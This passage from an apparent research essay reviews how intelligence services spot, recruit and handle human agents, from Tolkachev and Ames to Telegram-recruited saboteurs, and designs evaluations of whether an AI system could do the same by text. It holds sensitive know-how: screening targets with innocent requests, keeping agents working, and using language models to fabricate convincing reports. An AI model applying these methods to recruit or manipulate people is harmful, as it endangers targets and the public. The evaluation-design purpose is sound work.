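Most of these experiments involved asking strangers for small, lawful favours, usually for a good cause. According to *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, both techniques work only when the topic is prosocial. Ana Montes may have seen her spying for Cuba as prosocial, but John Walker, who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, probably did not see his that way.

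The experiment closest to Burkett's question contradicted his view. In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Köbis and colleagues tested whether people reach serious corruption gradually. Students played the head of a construction company who wanted a public contract. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, some players could invite an official to a banquet, which gave them an advantage in a quarter of the later bidding rounds. They could then add a private holiday, which gave them an advantage in all of the rounds. Other players could offer the holiday at once, for the same total cost.

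Pacific Standard's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* reports that, among 86 students, the odds of serious bribery were 4.82 times higher when the holiday was available straight away than when bribery built up gradually. As an invented example, if 20 percent of the gradual group had committed serious bribery, about 55 percent of the other group would have done so. The researchers found the same tendency across four experiments.

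One important difference between the game and recruitment is that nobody was trying to persuade the students. They were taking an advantage for themselves, and they had no friendship to protect and no officer reminding them of what they had already done. Still, the game shows that a gradual route can lead fewer people to a serious offence than an abrupt one.

One possible reason is that every extra step is another chance to stop. Suppose a share *a* of targets grant the small request, and a share *b* of those then grant the large one. Let *c* be the share who would grant the large request if the recruiter made it directly. If the recruiter drops everyone who refuses the small request, going gradually produces more agreements only if

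*a* × *b* > *c*

If 60 percent of targets agree to a small request and 40 percent of those then agree to the larger one, the gradual route recruits 24 percent of all targets. A direct request that recruits 30 percent does better, even though 30 percent is lower than the 40 percent success rate at the second step. A fair comparison has to count everyone the recruiter approached, including those who refused the small request.

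Research on misconduct in organisations is more favourable to Burkett. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* reviews work on a "moral slippery slope", in which people who have done something unethical tend to repeat it and go further. But they may do so because they were already more willing to cheat than other people, not because the first offence led to the later ones.

Laboratory experiments also provide some evidence of social proof. In *Crime as Conditional Rule Violation*, Engel (2021) found that participants often obeyed arbitrary and costly rules even when nobody enforced them, but became more likely to break a rule as they learned that more of their peers had done so. Rule-breaking is closer to recruitment than a charity request is, though breaking an experimenter's rule carries none of the danger of breaking a secrecy law.

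Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments combined authority with small steps. An experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks that rose 15 volts at a time to 450. The shocks were fake. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants and found that 43.6 percent went to the maximum. How directive and how legitimate the experimenter was both affected obedience. The small steps may also have contributed, since each shock was hardly worse than the last, but Grzyb and Doliński, in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, pointed out that nobody had yet shown this experimentally.

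An AI system that recruits by text might lose much of this pressure. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, cite another researcher's comparison of Milgram's conditions. On average, 55 percent of participants went to the end when stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with 11 percent when it didn't. The conditions differed in other ways, so the clash may not explain the whole gap. *The Role of the Face Itself in the Face Effect* adds evidence that people grant requests made in person partly because they are thinking about how the other person's face will react, whereas Tom could turn down a text message without looking at anyone.

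Claims to prestige may help recruiters less than they expect. The OSS told its officers to seem part of a powerful organisation from the start, because "prestige counts heavily". But *Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025) found that participants in a Milgram-style experiment were just as obedient when they thought it was a commercial marketing test as when they thought it was science.

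A suggestive anecdote about a real crime planned in secret comes from Watergate. Jeb Magruder, an official in Richard Nixon's 1972 re-election campaign, helped approve the plan to break into the Democrats' offices and wiretap them. The newsletter Makes Ya Think quotes his explanation that the group had first heard a $1 million plan involving kidnapping and call girls, so $250,000 seemed acceptable by comparison, and they did not want to send the planner away with nothing. Only Frederick LaRue, who had missed the first two meetings, strongly objected. The door-in-the-face theory would predict this, but it is one case, and Magruder had good reason to blame the way the plan was presented.

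### Is RASCLS better supported than MICE?

MICE is about why people spy, while RASCLS is about how to get someone to agree. MICE began as common sense, but Herbig could compare its categories with 209 actual cases. Burkett says that RASCLS rests on decades of experiments, which is a fair description of Cialdini's principles. But he doesn't compare officers trained to use RASCLS with officers trained in the older way, and he applies it to Ames and Popov already knowing that they spied.

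The experiments support the claim that some of these techniques make people slightly more likely to do small favours, but they don't show that the techniques work for recruiting spies. The bribery results are also a reason to doubt that gradual requests always help. The evidence for RASCLS as a way to recruit people is no firmer than the evidence for MICE.

Other writers have treated RASCLS as more established than Burkett did. Payne and Mienie (2023), in *RASCLS vs. Ransomware*, recommend training computer users in both MICE and RASCLS but report no test of whether the training works. Kremidas-Courtney (2026), in *What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI*, writes that CIA training shifted from MICE to Cialdini's principles in 2013. Burkett published only a proposal that year, with a note that the opinions were his own.

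### What the recruiter learns

By asking Tom for the practice timetable, Nora learns whether he is willing and able to get it. If she already knows one of the practice times, she can also check whether he is telling the truth. His reaction may give her some idea of whether he would report her if she asked for more.

The OSS list that Burkett reprints tells officers to learn about a target's character, interests and weaknesses before making an approach, and to hint before asking. It also tells them to let the target make the first concrete suggestions, to test reactions thoroughly before being open about what they want, and to leave themselves a way out if the target refuses.

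Starting with an innocent request can help a recruiter even if it makes nobody more likely to agree to the later pitch, because it can screen out people who would report the pitch. Suppose that, of 100 hypothetical targets, 10 would agree to a pitch, 60 would refuse and keep quiet, and 30 would refuse and report it. Pitching to all of them yields 10 agents and 30 reports. Now suppose the recruiter first makes a request too innocent for anyone to report, and 9 of the people who would agree to the pitch grant it, along with 20 of the quiet refusers and 3 of those who would report. Pitching only to these 32 people yields 9 agents and 3 reports.

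The small request in this example sorts people without changing anyone's mind. That sorting may be a better reason to go slowly than anything in the foot-in-the-door experiments. A test that scored only agreement would rate the reckless recruiter higher, with 10 agents to the slower recruiter's 9. To separate sorting from persuasion, an evaluator could randomly assign half of the stand-in targets to receive the pitch without the small request, then compare how many agree out of everyone approached in each group.

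An evaluator can also directly score how well the AI system assesses targets. Some stand-in targets could have secret instructions to lie about their access, or to report the recruiter after a certain kind of request. Before deciding whether to pitch a target, the system would state the probability that the target will report it. The evaluator would then compute a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what the targets' instructions say (1 for reporting, 0 for not reporting). Lower scores are better. If 30 percent of the targets would report, a system that gives 30 percent every time scores 0.21, so a system has to score below 0.21 to show that it learned anything about the individuals. Because the instructions are fixed in advance, the evaluator can score the forecast even when the system decides not to make the pitch, and can give it credit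 for avoiding a target who would have reported it.

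## Keeping a recruited person working

Once Tom agrees to send Westgate's notes every week, Nora has to keep the arrangement going until the final in May. She has to tell him what to look for and how to send it, keep her side of the bargain, notice when he is frightened, and check whether the notes are genuine. Case officers do the same work for years at a time, and most of it stays secret. The case of Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer who gave the CIA military secrets until his arrest in 1985, is an exception. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) describes it in detail, using the CIA's own files. Royden spent four decades at the CIA and admired the operation, but he also described much that went wrong.

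### Tolkachev's tasks, pay and fears

The CIA gave Tolkachev long lists of questions about Soviet aircraft and missiles. Many were outside his own work, so he had to sign secret documents out of his institute's library to answer them. In June 1980 he warned the CIA that if the KGB suspected a leak, the sign-out cards would identify him. CIA technicians forged a clean card, and he swapped it for the real one the following March. Each extra question had increased his chance of exposure but posed no risk to the people in Washington who wrote it.

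Training him did not go smoothly either, and a handler who could only give instructions would have got much less from him. His first miniature camera needed more light than his office had, and almost all of the film was unreadable. Tolkachev asked for an ordinary 35-mm camera so he could photograph documents at home during his lunch break, and by the end of 1979 he had handed over more than 150 rolls of excellent pictures. He also objected to dead drops, where one person hides a package for the other to collect. He argued that meetings were no riskier, since his case officer had to be free of surveillance either way, and he worried that a stranger might find the package. The CIA gave in and met him in person more than 20 times over the next five years.

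His pay took over a year to settle. When the CIA offered him rubles worth almost $100,000, he replied that by "six figures" he had meant six zeroes. Two months later he called his demands unrealistic and said he would just store the money, which he wanted as proof that the CIA valued his work. They agreed on a salary equal to the US president's, most of it held for him in the West. The CIA also supplied the rock music and drawing pencils he requested for his son, and razor blades that didn't hurt. A small payment might have insulted him, but spending a lot of cash could have exposed him, so CIA officers searched antique shops in several Western cities for old Russian jewellery that he could say his mother had left him.

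Tolkachev's stress was harder to manage because he hid it. He asked repeatedly for a suicide pill in case of arrest, and appealed in writing when the director of the CIA refused. In April 1983 security officers at his institute began investigating a leak about a system he had just described to the CIA. He expected arrest at any moment and burned or threw away his spying equipment. When his case officer met him that November, he seemed relaxed and happy. The CIA learned about the scare only afterwards, from notes he had handed over at the meeting.

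Many agents cope less well. Burkett writes that some burn out, and either stop producing or make so many mistakes that the case officer has to suspend the relationship for both people's safety. Tolkachev, by contrast, would not slow down. When his institute tightened its security in late 1982, CIA headquarters wanted him to stop for several months on full salary, but he smuggled his camera into the office instead. After the scare, the CIA refused to replace the 35-mm camera he had destroyed, then worried that he would buy one himself. It gave him extra miniature cameras partly to keep him happy.

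Despite all this care, the Soviets announced his arrest in 1985 and later confirmed that they had executed him. According to news reports at the time, a former CIA officer, Edward Lee Howard, had betrayed him. A test that scores exposure should therefore separate exposures that the handler's choices caused from those that no handler could have prevented.

### Changing officers and stopping

Tolkachev's first case officer, John Guilsher, left Moscow in 1980. The CIA worried about how Tolkachev would react, but he accepted his new case officer without hesitation. Other agents find the change much harder. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running*, the former CIA officer Marc Polymeropoulos recalls an agent who told him, "really I am spying for you, not the US government". Polymeropoulos thinks the bond that makes a recruitment succeed later makes a transfer difficult. That might explain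 why Tolkachev accepted the change so easily, since he had volunteered to spy for reasons that had nothing to do with Guilsher.

When a transfer fails, the agent may refuse to continue, or may keep coming to meetings but gradually bring less. The new officer also inherits the previous officer's promises. In SPYSCAPE's *Agent Handling 101*, another former CIA officer, Ryan Hillsberg, describes how the agency ends a relationship with someone who no longer has useful information. An officer sits down with the agent, often with a written summary of what the CIA promised, and may offer a final payment. But officers can't always keep promises a colleague made, because budgets and circumstances change. A badly treated agent may go to the press or to their own government, so the officer tries to part on good terms.

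A plan for ending an agent's work can also fail because the agent rejects it. The CIA drew up plans to smuggle Tolkachev and his family out of the Soviet Union, but he refused them twice. He would not go without his wife, who had said she could never leave Moscow, or his son, who didn't want to lose his friends.

### How a single sale became nine years of spying

Aldrich Ames ran the CIA branch that checked whether the agency's Soviet operations were secure. In early 1985 he was worried about debts from his divorce. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he planned what he called a "scam". He would charge the KGB $50,000 for the names of a few Soviets who had offered to spy for the CIA. The CIA believed these Soviets were really working for the KGB, so the KGB presumably knew their names already.

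On 16 April Ames left an envelope at the Soviet embassy in Washington containing the cases, a page from a CIA directory with his own name highlighted, and his price. On 15 May a KGB officer at the embassy showed him a note agreeing to pay. Two days later Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat whom Ames was officially assessing as a possible CIA source, gave him the cash. Ames later told the committee's chairman that he had thought he was done at that point.

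The best-known explanation of what changed Ames's mind comes from Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's head of counterintelligence at the embassy. In his memoir, quoted by Burkett, Cherkashin says he told Ames that the KGB's one concern was Ames's security and that it would follow any rules he set. He then asked how the KGB could protect Ames without knowing who could inform the CIA about him. Ames wrote down the names of nearly all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union and asked only that these people not find out anything about him.

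Cherkashin didn't have to threaten Ames, who was already in danger because any CIA source inside the KGB might hear about the American who had sold secrets for $50,000. Once Ames accepted that the KGB was trying to protect him, he could see naming those sources as a sensible precaution rather than a second, much larger betrayal. Protecting Ames also gave the two men a shared task that would continue after the money had changed hands.

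Ames, however, told investigators that he gave Chuvakhin several pounds of documents on 13 June, identifying more than ten important sources, without any prompting from the KGB or promise of more money. He described the weeks before as a kind of sleepwalking. He felt he had crossed a line and could not go back, and he knew he could have as much money as he would ever need. He also admitted that he had wanted to get rid of the people best placed to expose him.

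Both men said that Ames named the sources partly to protect himself, but they disagreed about whose idea it was. Neither is an ideal witness. The publisher of Cherkashin's *Spy Handler* promotes it as a refutation of other versions, and Cherkashin, as a retired recruiter, has an obvious interest in looking persuasive. Ames said that he could not really reconstruct his own thinking. If Ames was right about whose idea it was, the KGB's main achievement that spring was to pay quickly and stay in touch. Money also mattered more than the conversation about safety suggests. Chuvakhin regularly brought $20,000 to $50,000 to his lunches with Ames, and late in 1985 the KGB promised Ames another $2 million, which he said "sealed his cooperation".

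The KGB then put Ames in danger by arresting so many of the people he had named that the CIA began looking for a leak. His handlers told him that they regretted the arrests but that their political leaders had felt they had little choice. The KGB also spread the story that Howard was to blame and made some arrested sources appear to be free. Ames kept spying until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. The Associated Press' *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets, dies* (2026) reported that he died in prison in January 2026.

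### Threats and money as discipline

Threats would probably have made Ames a much worse agent, if Burkett is right that coerced agents are resentful and do as little as they can. The FBI can offer an informant a choice between cooperation and jail because it works in the United States and has legal authority there. A CIA officer meets agents in countries where the meeting may be illegal and a resentful agent has more chances to betray or attack him.

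A threat also works only on things the handler can see. If Nora threatened to tell Westgate's captain what Tom had done, Tom would probably keep sending notes. But he could leave out the one page that mattered, and she would have no way of knowing it existed. Burkett argues from experience and does not compare coerced agents with willing ones, and there are too few recorded American cases of coercion to make that comparison. His argument is still persuasive for work that depends on the agent's initiative, but it is weaker for a simple errand, such as leaving a door unlocked, because the handler needs the agent to do only the minimum.

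Withholding pay to enforce discipline has a similar effect. Felix, the former operations officer, thought it reduced an agent to "a mere pensioner". A person whose income depends on pleasing the handler has a reason to bring something to every meeting, even when he has no new information. Tolkachev, by contrast, stayed on full salary while he stood down, so he lost no income by being careful.

An evaluator could give an AI system control over a stand-in agent's payments and arrange for the agent's reports to become less detailed for an innocent reason, such as a change of job. The system might ask what had happened, or it might cut the payments. If it cut them, the evaluator could check whether the next reports contained more made-up information.

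### Five signs of influence

Burkett wants his five questions about an agent's behaviour to replace arguments about control, which case officers tend to equate with money. In the table, Tom fails all five, even though he sincerely tells Nora that he likes and trusts her.

| Burkett's question | How Tom could fail it | What a test could record |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent fully disclose where his information comes from? | He won't say which teammate told him about a new opening | The share of reports with a named source that matches the stand-in's brief |
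| Has he tried to limit the subjects he will report on? | He reports on everyone except his best friend | Which subjects he avoids |
| Does he admit ignorance, and take reasonable risks to find out? | He guesses, so as not to disappoint her | His replies to questions that his brief cannot answer, and whether he follows them up |
| Does he knowingly provide information that would get him into trouble? | He sends only what any spectator could have seen | The share of reports that would incriminate him |
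| How closely does he follow directions about collecting information and meetings? | He sends the notes from the club's computer after she asked him not to | The share of directions he carries out |

A questionnaire about trust would miss all of these failures, because Tom can say he trusts Nora without taking the risks involved in giving up a friend's name or sending an incriminating file. If Tom likes Nora, the third failure may even be more likely. James Lawler, a CIA recruiter quoted by Engelsberg Ideas, said that many of his agents treated him as a therapist and wondered what else they could steal to please him. An agent that eager to please might send a plausible guess rather than report that he had found nothing.

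The five questions give an imperfect score. Tolkachev rejected dead drops, kept taking photographs when the CIA wanted him to stop, and said nothing for months about the worst scare of his career. He would lose marks on following directions, yet he was one of the most productive agents the CIA ever had. A double agent, who pretends to work for one service while serving another, might score very well, because his real employers could approve the incriminating documents and make sure he turned up on time.

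### Checking the agent and the reports

Source validation means checking that an agent has the access he claims, that his reports are true, and that he is not secretly working for the other side. After Tolkachev's first meeting, a senior military recipient of his reports said they agreed fully with what the United States already knew from photographs and intercepted communications. But the reports were valuable for the other information in them, which nobody could check. Validation usually depends on trusting such information because the parts an officer can confirm are true. A hostile service can exploit this by giving a double agent true but harmless facts to report.

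The CIA nearly lost the whole operation because it feared that trick. Tolkachev first approached an American in January 1977, and the CIA took more than a year to answer because he might have been a "dangle", a false volunteer under KGB control. In his last note before the CIA contacted him, he wrote that he would give up if this attempt failed too. Trusting a false volunteer is just as easy a mistake to make. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) describes Aleksandr Zhomov, a false volunteer whom the KGB sent to the CIA as part of its campaign to protect Ames. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports that in June 1988, in what was probably the same operation, a KGB officer gave the CIA information blaming five of its losses on carelessness by the sources or their case officers. CIA officers disagreed about whether the information was genuine and spent much of the next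 two years analysing it.

Genuine agents invent things too. Mulligan lists several reasons, including losing access, fearing dismissal and wanting more money. He argues that language models make inventions easier to produce and harder to detect. Few people can make up a convincing stream of secrets for years, but a model given details of an agent's workplace and past reports can make up much of it for them. It can also help someone pose as a source when they have an impressive job title but no real access.

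A language model could make it much harder to catch a source who invents his reports. Suppose a case officer can check five facts in each batch of reports, and the source, working without a model, has an even chance of getting each one right. The chance that all five pass is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If a model raises his accuracy to 90 percent, the chance becomes 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The officer would need to check 33 facts to bring it back down to 3 percent. The accuracy figures are hypothetical, and the calculation treats each guess as independent, but few officers could find 33 facts to check in every batch.

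Mulligan also expects AI to help with validation. He cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, though he doubts it would do as well in the field. The system relied on facial movements, gaze and head position, so it would not help an AI that handles people by text. Such an AI would have to compare each report with earlier ones and with independent evidence, and ask questions the agent could not predict.

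An AI handler needs to be good at detecting lies as well as telling them, and there is no reason to assume that a system good at one is good at the other. An evaluator could test detection by secretly telling some stand-in agents to start inventing reports halfway through. The score would also need to count the honest agents the system wrongly accused, because a system that distrusted everybody would catch every inventor but soon lose all its agents.

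### What handling would demand of an AI system

Memory is the most obvious requirement. Over several years, Tolkachev's case officers had to keep track of his pay, his illnesses, the colour of his building pass and his son's taste in music. Engelsberg Ideas illustrates how heavily agents depend on their handlers with the story of an agent who told his CIA officer that the officer would probably think about him once or twice a month, but that he would think about the officer every day. An agent that dependent would probably notice if his handler forgot his daughter's operation. An evaluator could have stand-in agents mention a worry in the first week and return to it in the tenth, without repeating the details.

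The system also has to keep seeming like the same person. It has an advantage over human officers here, because a new copy can inherit the full record of every conversation. But a new version of the model might write differently or make different judgements, and an agent who believes he is dealing with one trusted friend could suspect that somebody else had taken over the account. Evaluators could replace the model midway through a test without telling the stand-in agents, and count how many became suspicious or stopped working. Keeping all the records together also creates a risk, since one leak could expose everyone the system handles.

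It may be harder to train a system to ask an agent for less when the situation calls for it. If developers reward the system for the number of reports it collects, it has an incentive to give a man like Tolkachev the camera he wants. A test could include one agent who offers to take a foolish risk and another who says he is fine but answers more slowly and makes small mistakes. The right response to both would lower that week's output, so the evaluator would have to judge the system over a longer period.

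Finally, any long relationship is likely to include a broken promise. After the arrests that endangered Ames, his KGB handlers admitted the problem, gave a reason and kept paying him, while their service tried to divert suspicion. Nobody can tell which of these kept him working, or whether he felt it was too late to stop. A controlled test could give clearer evidence if the evaluator delayed a payment that the AI system had promised, left the system to deal with the agent's complaint, and compared the agent's next few reports with those of agents paid on time.

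## Recruitment carried out entirely online

Tolkachev and Ames both met their handlers in person. Russian, Iranian and Chinese intelligence services now also recruit people by message, often without any officer meeting them. An AI system that recruits by text would work under the same limits, so these cases are the closest human baseline. The baseline is rough because most public information about the cases comes from arrests, indictments and official warnings.

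### Saboteurs hired over Telegram

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European countries expelled about 600 Russian diplomats, most of them intelligence officers. Late that year, European officials began to notice offers of odd jobs in online groups, many of them on the messaging service Telegram. Most were aimed at Russian speakers and promised payment in cryptocurrency. Polish intelligence officers call the people who take these jobs "single-use agents". *Inside Russia's Secret Campaign of Sabotage in Europe*, a New Yorker article by Yaffa, tells the story of one of them, a Ukrainian teenager called Daniil Bardadim.

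Bardadim was 17 when he left Ukraine for Poland in March 2024 with about $75. Serhiy Chaliy, who had owned the petrol station where Bardadim once worked, gave him small sums for food and lodging and told him to keep a record of what he owed. Bardadim's first job was to fetch a car from Romania. In April Chaliy offered him and a friend regular money for leaving a package in a shopping centre. An anonymous contact called Q then took over by text. Q first asked for photographs and videos of an IKEA store in Vilnius, and a few weeks later had Bardadim start a fire there.

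The fire did almost €500,000 of damage. Chaliy never paid the large sums he had promised. He let Bardadim keep the car, and the two teenagers ended up sleeping in it. Q next sent Bardadim to film a fire at a Warsaw shopping centre, then to collect another package in Vilnius and take it to Riga. Lithuanian police arrested him on the bus in May, no more than about six weeks after Chaliy's offer. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

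The police were waiting because of a woman whom Yaffa calls Anna. An old acquaintance had asked her to pick up a package as a favour, and a Telegram user called Warrior then sent her instructions. She grew uneasy, partly because his profile showed weapons and a Russian flag, and alerted the authorities through a friend of her sister. The police replaced the package's contents with harmless copies and a tracker, and told her to keep writing to Warrior, who thanked her and did not notice that she had reported him.

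Q had trouble supervising Bardadim too. Q demanded photographs as proof of each step, and accepted a picture Bardadim had found on the internet as proof of one purchase. Bardadim also brought his friend along after Chaliy had told him to keep the trip secret, and bought only half of the materials to limit the damage. He was a poor agent by Burkett's test of how closely an agent follows directions, but he still started the fire.

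Other recruits went from trivial tasks to serious ones. A group in Lublin, Poland, began with flyers and stickers and went on to place cameras along railway lines that carried aid to Ukraine. Their handler offered $10,000 to anyone who derailed a train, but police arrested the group before anyone did. A man in Latvia who had gone on Telegram to buy marijuana ended up painting graffiti outside a NATO centre and later photographing an airbase. The authorities caught him after he dropped a page of handwritten instructions in public. Pay was usually low. Three men who left coffins near the Eiffel Tower said they had earned several hundred euros.

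Bardadim was younger than most. *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) analysed 145 of these agents, who were mostly men and typically in their mid-thirties. More than a third took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in several countries, so "single-use" is misleading for many of them. In *Dismissing Russian Agents as Disposable Misses How Espionage Works* (The Moscow Times, 2026), the intelligence scholar Kevin Riehle objects to the similar label "disposable". He points out that Soviet services also started people on simple observations and directed them remotely by radio, and that some became productive agents.

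The sources disagree about motive. A Polish security officer told Yaffa that only two of the 62 sabotage suspects arrested in Poland acted mainly out of sympathy for Russia. But in The European Circle's *Low-level agents in Germany* (2025), the terrorism expert Hans-Jakob Schindler says recruiters find most low-level agents in Russia-friendly Telegram channels, where the agents have expressed pro-Russian views. Both could be right, since recruiters may find people in political channels and then persuade them with money. Recruits in Poland and Germany may also differ.

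Recruiters don't seem to need much training for this work. The New York Times' *The Ex-Taxi Driver at the Center of Russia’s Shadow War* identifies the man behind the "Warrior" accounts as a former taxi driver named Kolosovsky. An evaluator who compared an AI system only with trained case officers could therefore judge it harmless even if it was already as good as the people who run some of these operations.

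### Israelis recruited for Iran

Iran sometimes approaches Israelis openly. In May 2026 thousands received text messages that offered money for intelligence work and told them to contact an Iranian embassy or an online operative. Most recruitment is less blatant, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Rabbis emerge as key voices warning Israelis about Iranian spy recruitment*. Iranian agents set up Telegram accounts under false names, ask for something easy, and work up to requesting information about infrastructure and air defences. By July 2026 prosecutors had brought indictments in more than 60 cases, against soldiers and civilians, Jews and Arabs, and religious and secular people.

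The first tasks can be almost meaningless. One young man had to buy a packet of cigarettes and photograph it, and another recruit sent a video of a hotel lobby. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran*, drawing on reporting by Haaretz, says most of the detainees it describes thought they had found ordinary work. None had access to classified information, and nearly all earned a few hundred dollars at most.

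An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, based largely on research by the Dor Moriah Analytical Center, gives a scale of payments. Recruits earned $50 to $200 for graffiti or photographing public places, $200 to $1,000 for arson or watching a hospital, and $1,000 to $5,000 for photographing military sites or recruiting others. Handlers promised $60,000 to $200,000 for preparing an assassination. Because these largest sums were promises, they don't contradict the much smaller sums that Haaretz found. The article also says that some recruits went from first contact to assassination planning in nine days, which would be very fast for a traditional case officer.

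The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran* reports a December 2026 indictment of five people aged 19 to 22. Prosecutors say an acquaintance in Ukraine offered one of them, a student, work watching people suspected of theft or infidelity. The student brought in a soldier, who brought in two more people. A Telegram user called "Advokat auto" assigned them tasks that included filming the home of a researcher who studied Iran, filming a naval base and burying bags of chlorine. The student received $400 in cryptocurrency, and he and his girlfriend were to get another $3,000 if they located the researcher. The contact lasted through October and November, and the arrests came in November.

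The indictment also records refusals, which public evidence rarely includes. The couple refused to photograph a balloon once they learned it was at a military base. When the soldier asked a woman in Eilat to film the naval base again, she recognised it and refused. Another recruit initially refused to photograph an airport and told two of the others that the request was clearly Iranian espionage, to which one of them allegedly answered that they should demand more money.

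If prosecutors are right about that exchange, some of the group began as unwitting helpers and stayed on after realising what they were doing. That would make them human agents in the full sense, although nobody openly tried to recruit them. An evaluator should therefore record when each stand-in target first suspects the truth and what the target does next. Counting everyone who completes an errand would mix people the AI system has fooled with people it has recruited.

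Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, counted 25 people indicted for spying for Iran and 120 thwarted incidents in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. It is mostly unclear how investigators found the defendants, partly because courts hear some of the cases in private.

### Consulting jobs for people with access

On 3 June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that Chinese military intelligence was using job sites to reach people in government and the armed forces. According to the Government of Canada's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026), the recruiters pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or human resources firms and advertise for foreign policy and defence analysts. Many applicants have no direct access to classified information, so the recruiters press them for "non-public"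 information instead.

A week later the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had seized 13 websites of fake consulting companies. The people behind them had been creating such sites since November 2023 and advertised on freelance and job platforms, mainly to reach current and former holders of security clearances. They paid for research reports, then pushed the writers for "exclusive" or "insider" material. Contracts and confidentiality agreements made the companies look legitimate and gave recruits an ordinary reason to keep quiet about the work.

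The recruiters offered large sums for reports based on public sources, and larger sums for sensitive and eventually classified material, according to intelNews' *Probe uncovers network of fake websites enticing Westerners to spy for China* (2026). The Justice Department did not publish the amounts. In a separate approach, a man calling himself a Singaporean consultant offered $10,000 to a staff member of the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, according to FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026).

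The deception was sometimes careless. One company's supposed staff had the same names as characters in the comedy film *Anchorman*. Another website copied the name and logo of Horizzen, a real consultancy in Brisbane, which began to get calls and emails from people applying for jobs it had never advertised. That suggests the adverts were attracting applicants, but the Justice Department did not say how many people sent in reports, how long they continued or whether any gave up secrets. According to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026), the operators have denied that any foreign government was involved, and Beijing has called similar accusations "pure fabrication".

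The human operators used AI-generated photographs of invented employees to help them recruit, but nothing in the Justice Department's account indicates that an AI system conducted the conversations.

### Why arrests don't give a success rate

Calculating how often any of these approaches works requires knowing how many people the recruiters contacted. For Iran, the Jerusalem Post opinion article mentions security assessments that as many as 1,000 Israelis may have been approached in recent years. It also cites a Washington Institute review that found more than 45 Israelis implicated in Iranian operations between 2013 and 2025. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 4.5 percent. But the text messages of May 2026 reached thousands of people in one month, and Shalom Ben-Hanan, a former Shin Bet official, thinks Iran might be satisfied with one or two recruits from thousands of messages,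 which would be a rate of 0.1 percent or less.

The first figure combines two counts that different people made for different purposes, and the second is a guess about what Iran would accept, so neither is a conversion rate. Both could also be roughly right for different methods, since a mass text message is very different from a personal conversation on Telegram.

Refusals are just as hard to count. Most people who ignore a strange job offer never tell anyone about it, and neither do successful agents. After two teenagers allegedly collected data from wireless networks in The Hague, a Dutch security source told Yaffa that the authorities have little chance of catching people for such crimes and that many more cases go undetected. Riehle worries that unidentified Russian agents are moving on to more complex tasks. Even the number of attacks is uncertain. In EBU's *Playing with fire*, the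 Czech foreign minister Jan Lipavský counts 500 suspicious incidents in Europe in 2024, 100 of them attributed to Russia. Some suspected sabotage turns out to have other causes. Paulina Piasecka, a Polish expert on such threats, told Yaffa that she had blamed Russia for three transformer fires until detailed reports convinced her that a heat wave had caused them.

Retention is also hard to estimate. Schuurman found that more than a third of known agents took part in several operations. That share may be too high, because each extra operation is another chance to get caught and enter the data, or too low, because an arrest after the first operation prevents a second. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Evaluators who want a human success rate to compare with an AI system's will have to measure it using human recruiters and stand-in targets.

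### Which steps work at a distance

The cases are better evidence of what remote recruiters can do than of how often they do it. The table lists what they have achieved at each step of the recruitment cycle and notes where the evidence is limited.

| Step | What recruiters have done remotely | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Attracted people through job adverts, Telegram groups and mass texts | Finding the one person who has a particular kind of access |
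| Assessing | Used small tasks to see who would cooperate | Recognising someone like Anna, who went to the police |
| Developing | Raised the difficulty and the pay, sometimes within days | Building a friendship like Kisevalter's with Popov |
| Recruiting | Got people to agree to surveillance and arson | Getting a well-placed person to agree knowingly to betray an employer or country |
| Handling | Sent instructions and checked photographs | Noticing stress, catching false proof and keeping someone willing for years |
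| Transferring or ending | Continued from a new account | Ending the relationship without an arrest or a complaint |

Low standards explain much of this success. Arkadiusz Nyzio, a Polish researcher, told Yaffa that traditional agents get into specific places to collect guarded secrets, whereas single-use agents matter because together they tie up the police and make people feel unsafe. If Bardadim had refused, Q could have looked for somebody else to burn something else. Chaliy let Bardadim sleep in a car, but the CIA had reason to spend years on Tolkachev's pay, equipment and worries because he would have been harder to replace.

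More serious tasks have sometimes involved travel. *Iran’s Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026) describes the case of Moti Maman, a 72-year-old Israeli accused of entering Iran twice and discussing attacks there with Iranian agents. The Jerusalem Post opinion article says that Turkey has become a central meeting place for handlers and recruits. This could mean recruits need to meet a handler before agreeing to such dangerous tasks, but handlers may also want meetings to train recruits or check that they are not working for the Shin Bet.

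Meetings with an agent serve several purposes, some of which don't require a case officer. Tolkachev's officers used them to give him cameras and money, collect film and see how he was. Q delivered equipment through a luggage locker. An AI system could pay a courier to do the same, but it would still have to notice from text alone that an agent like Tolkachev was frightened, which his own officer failed to notice in person.

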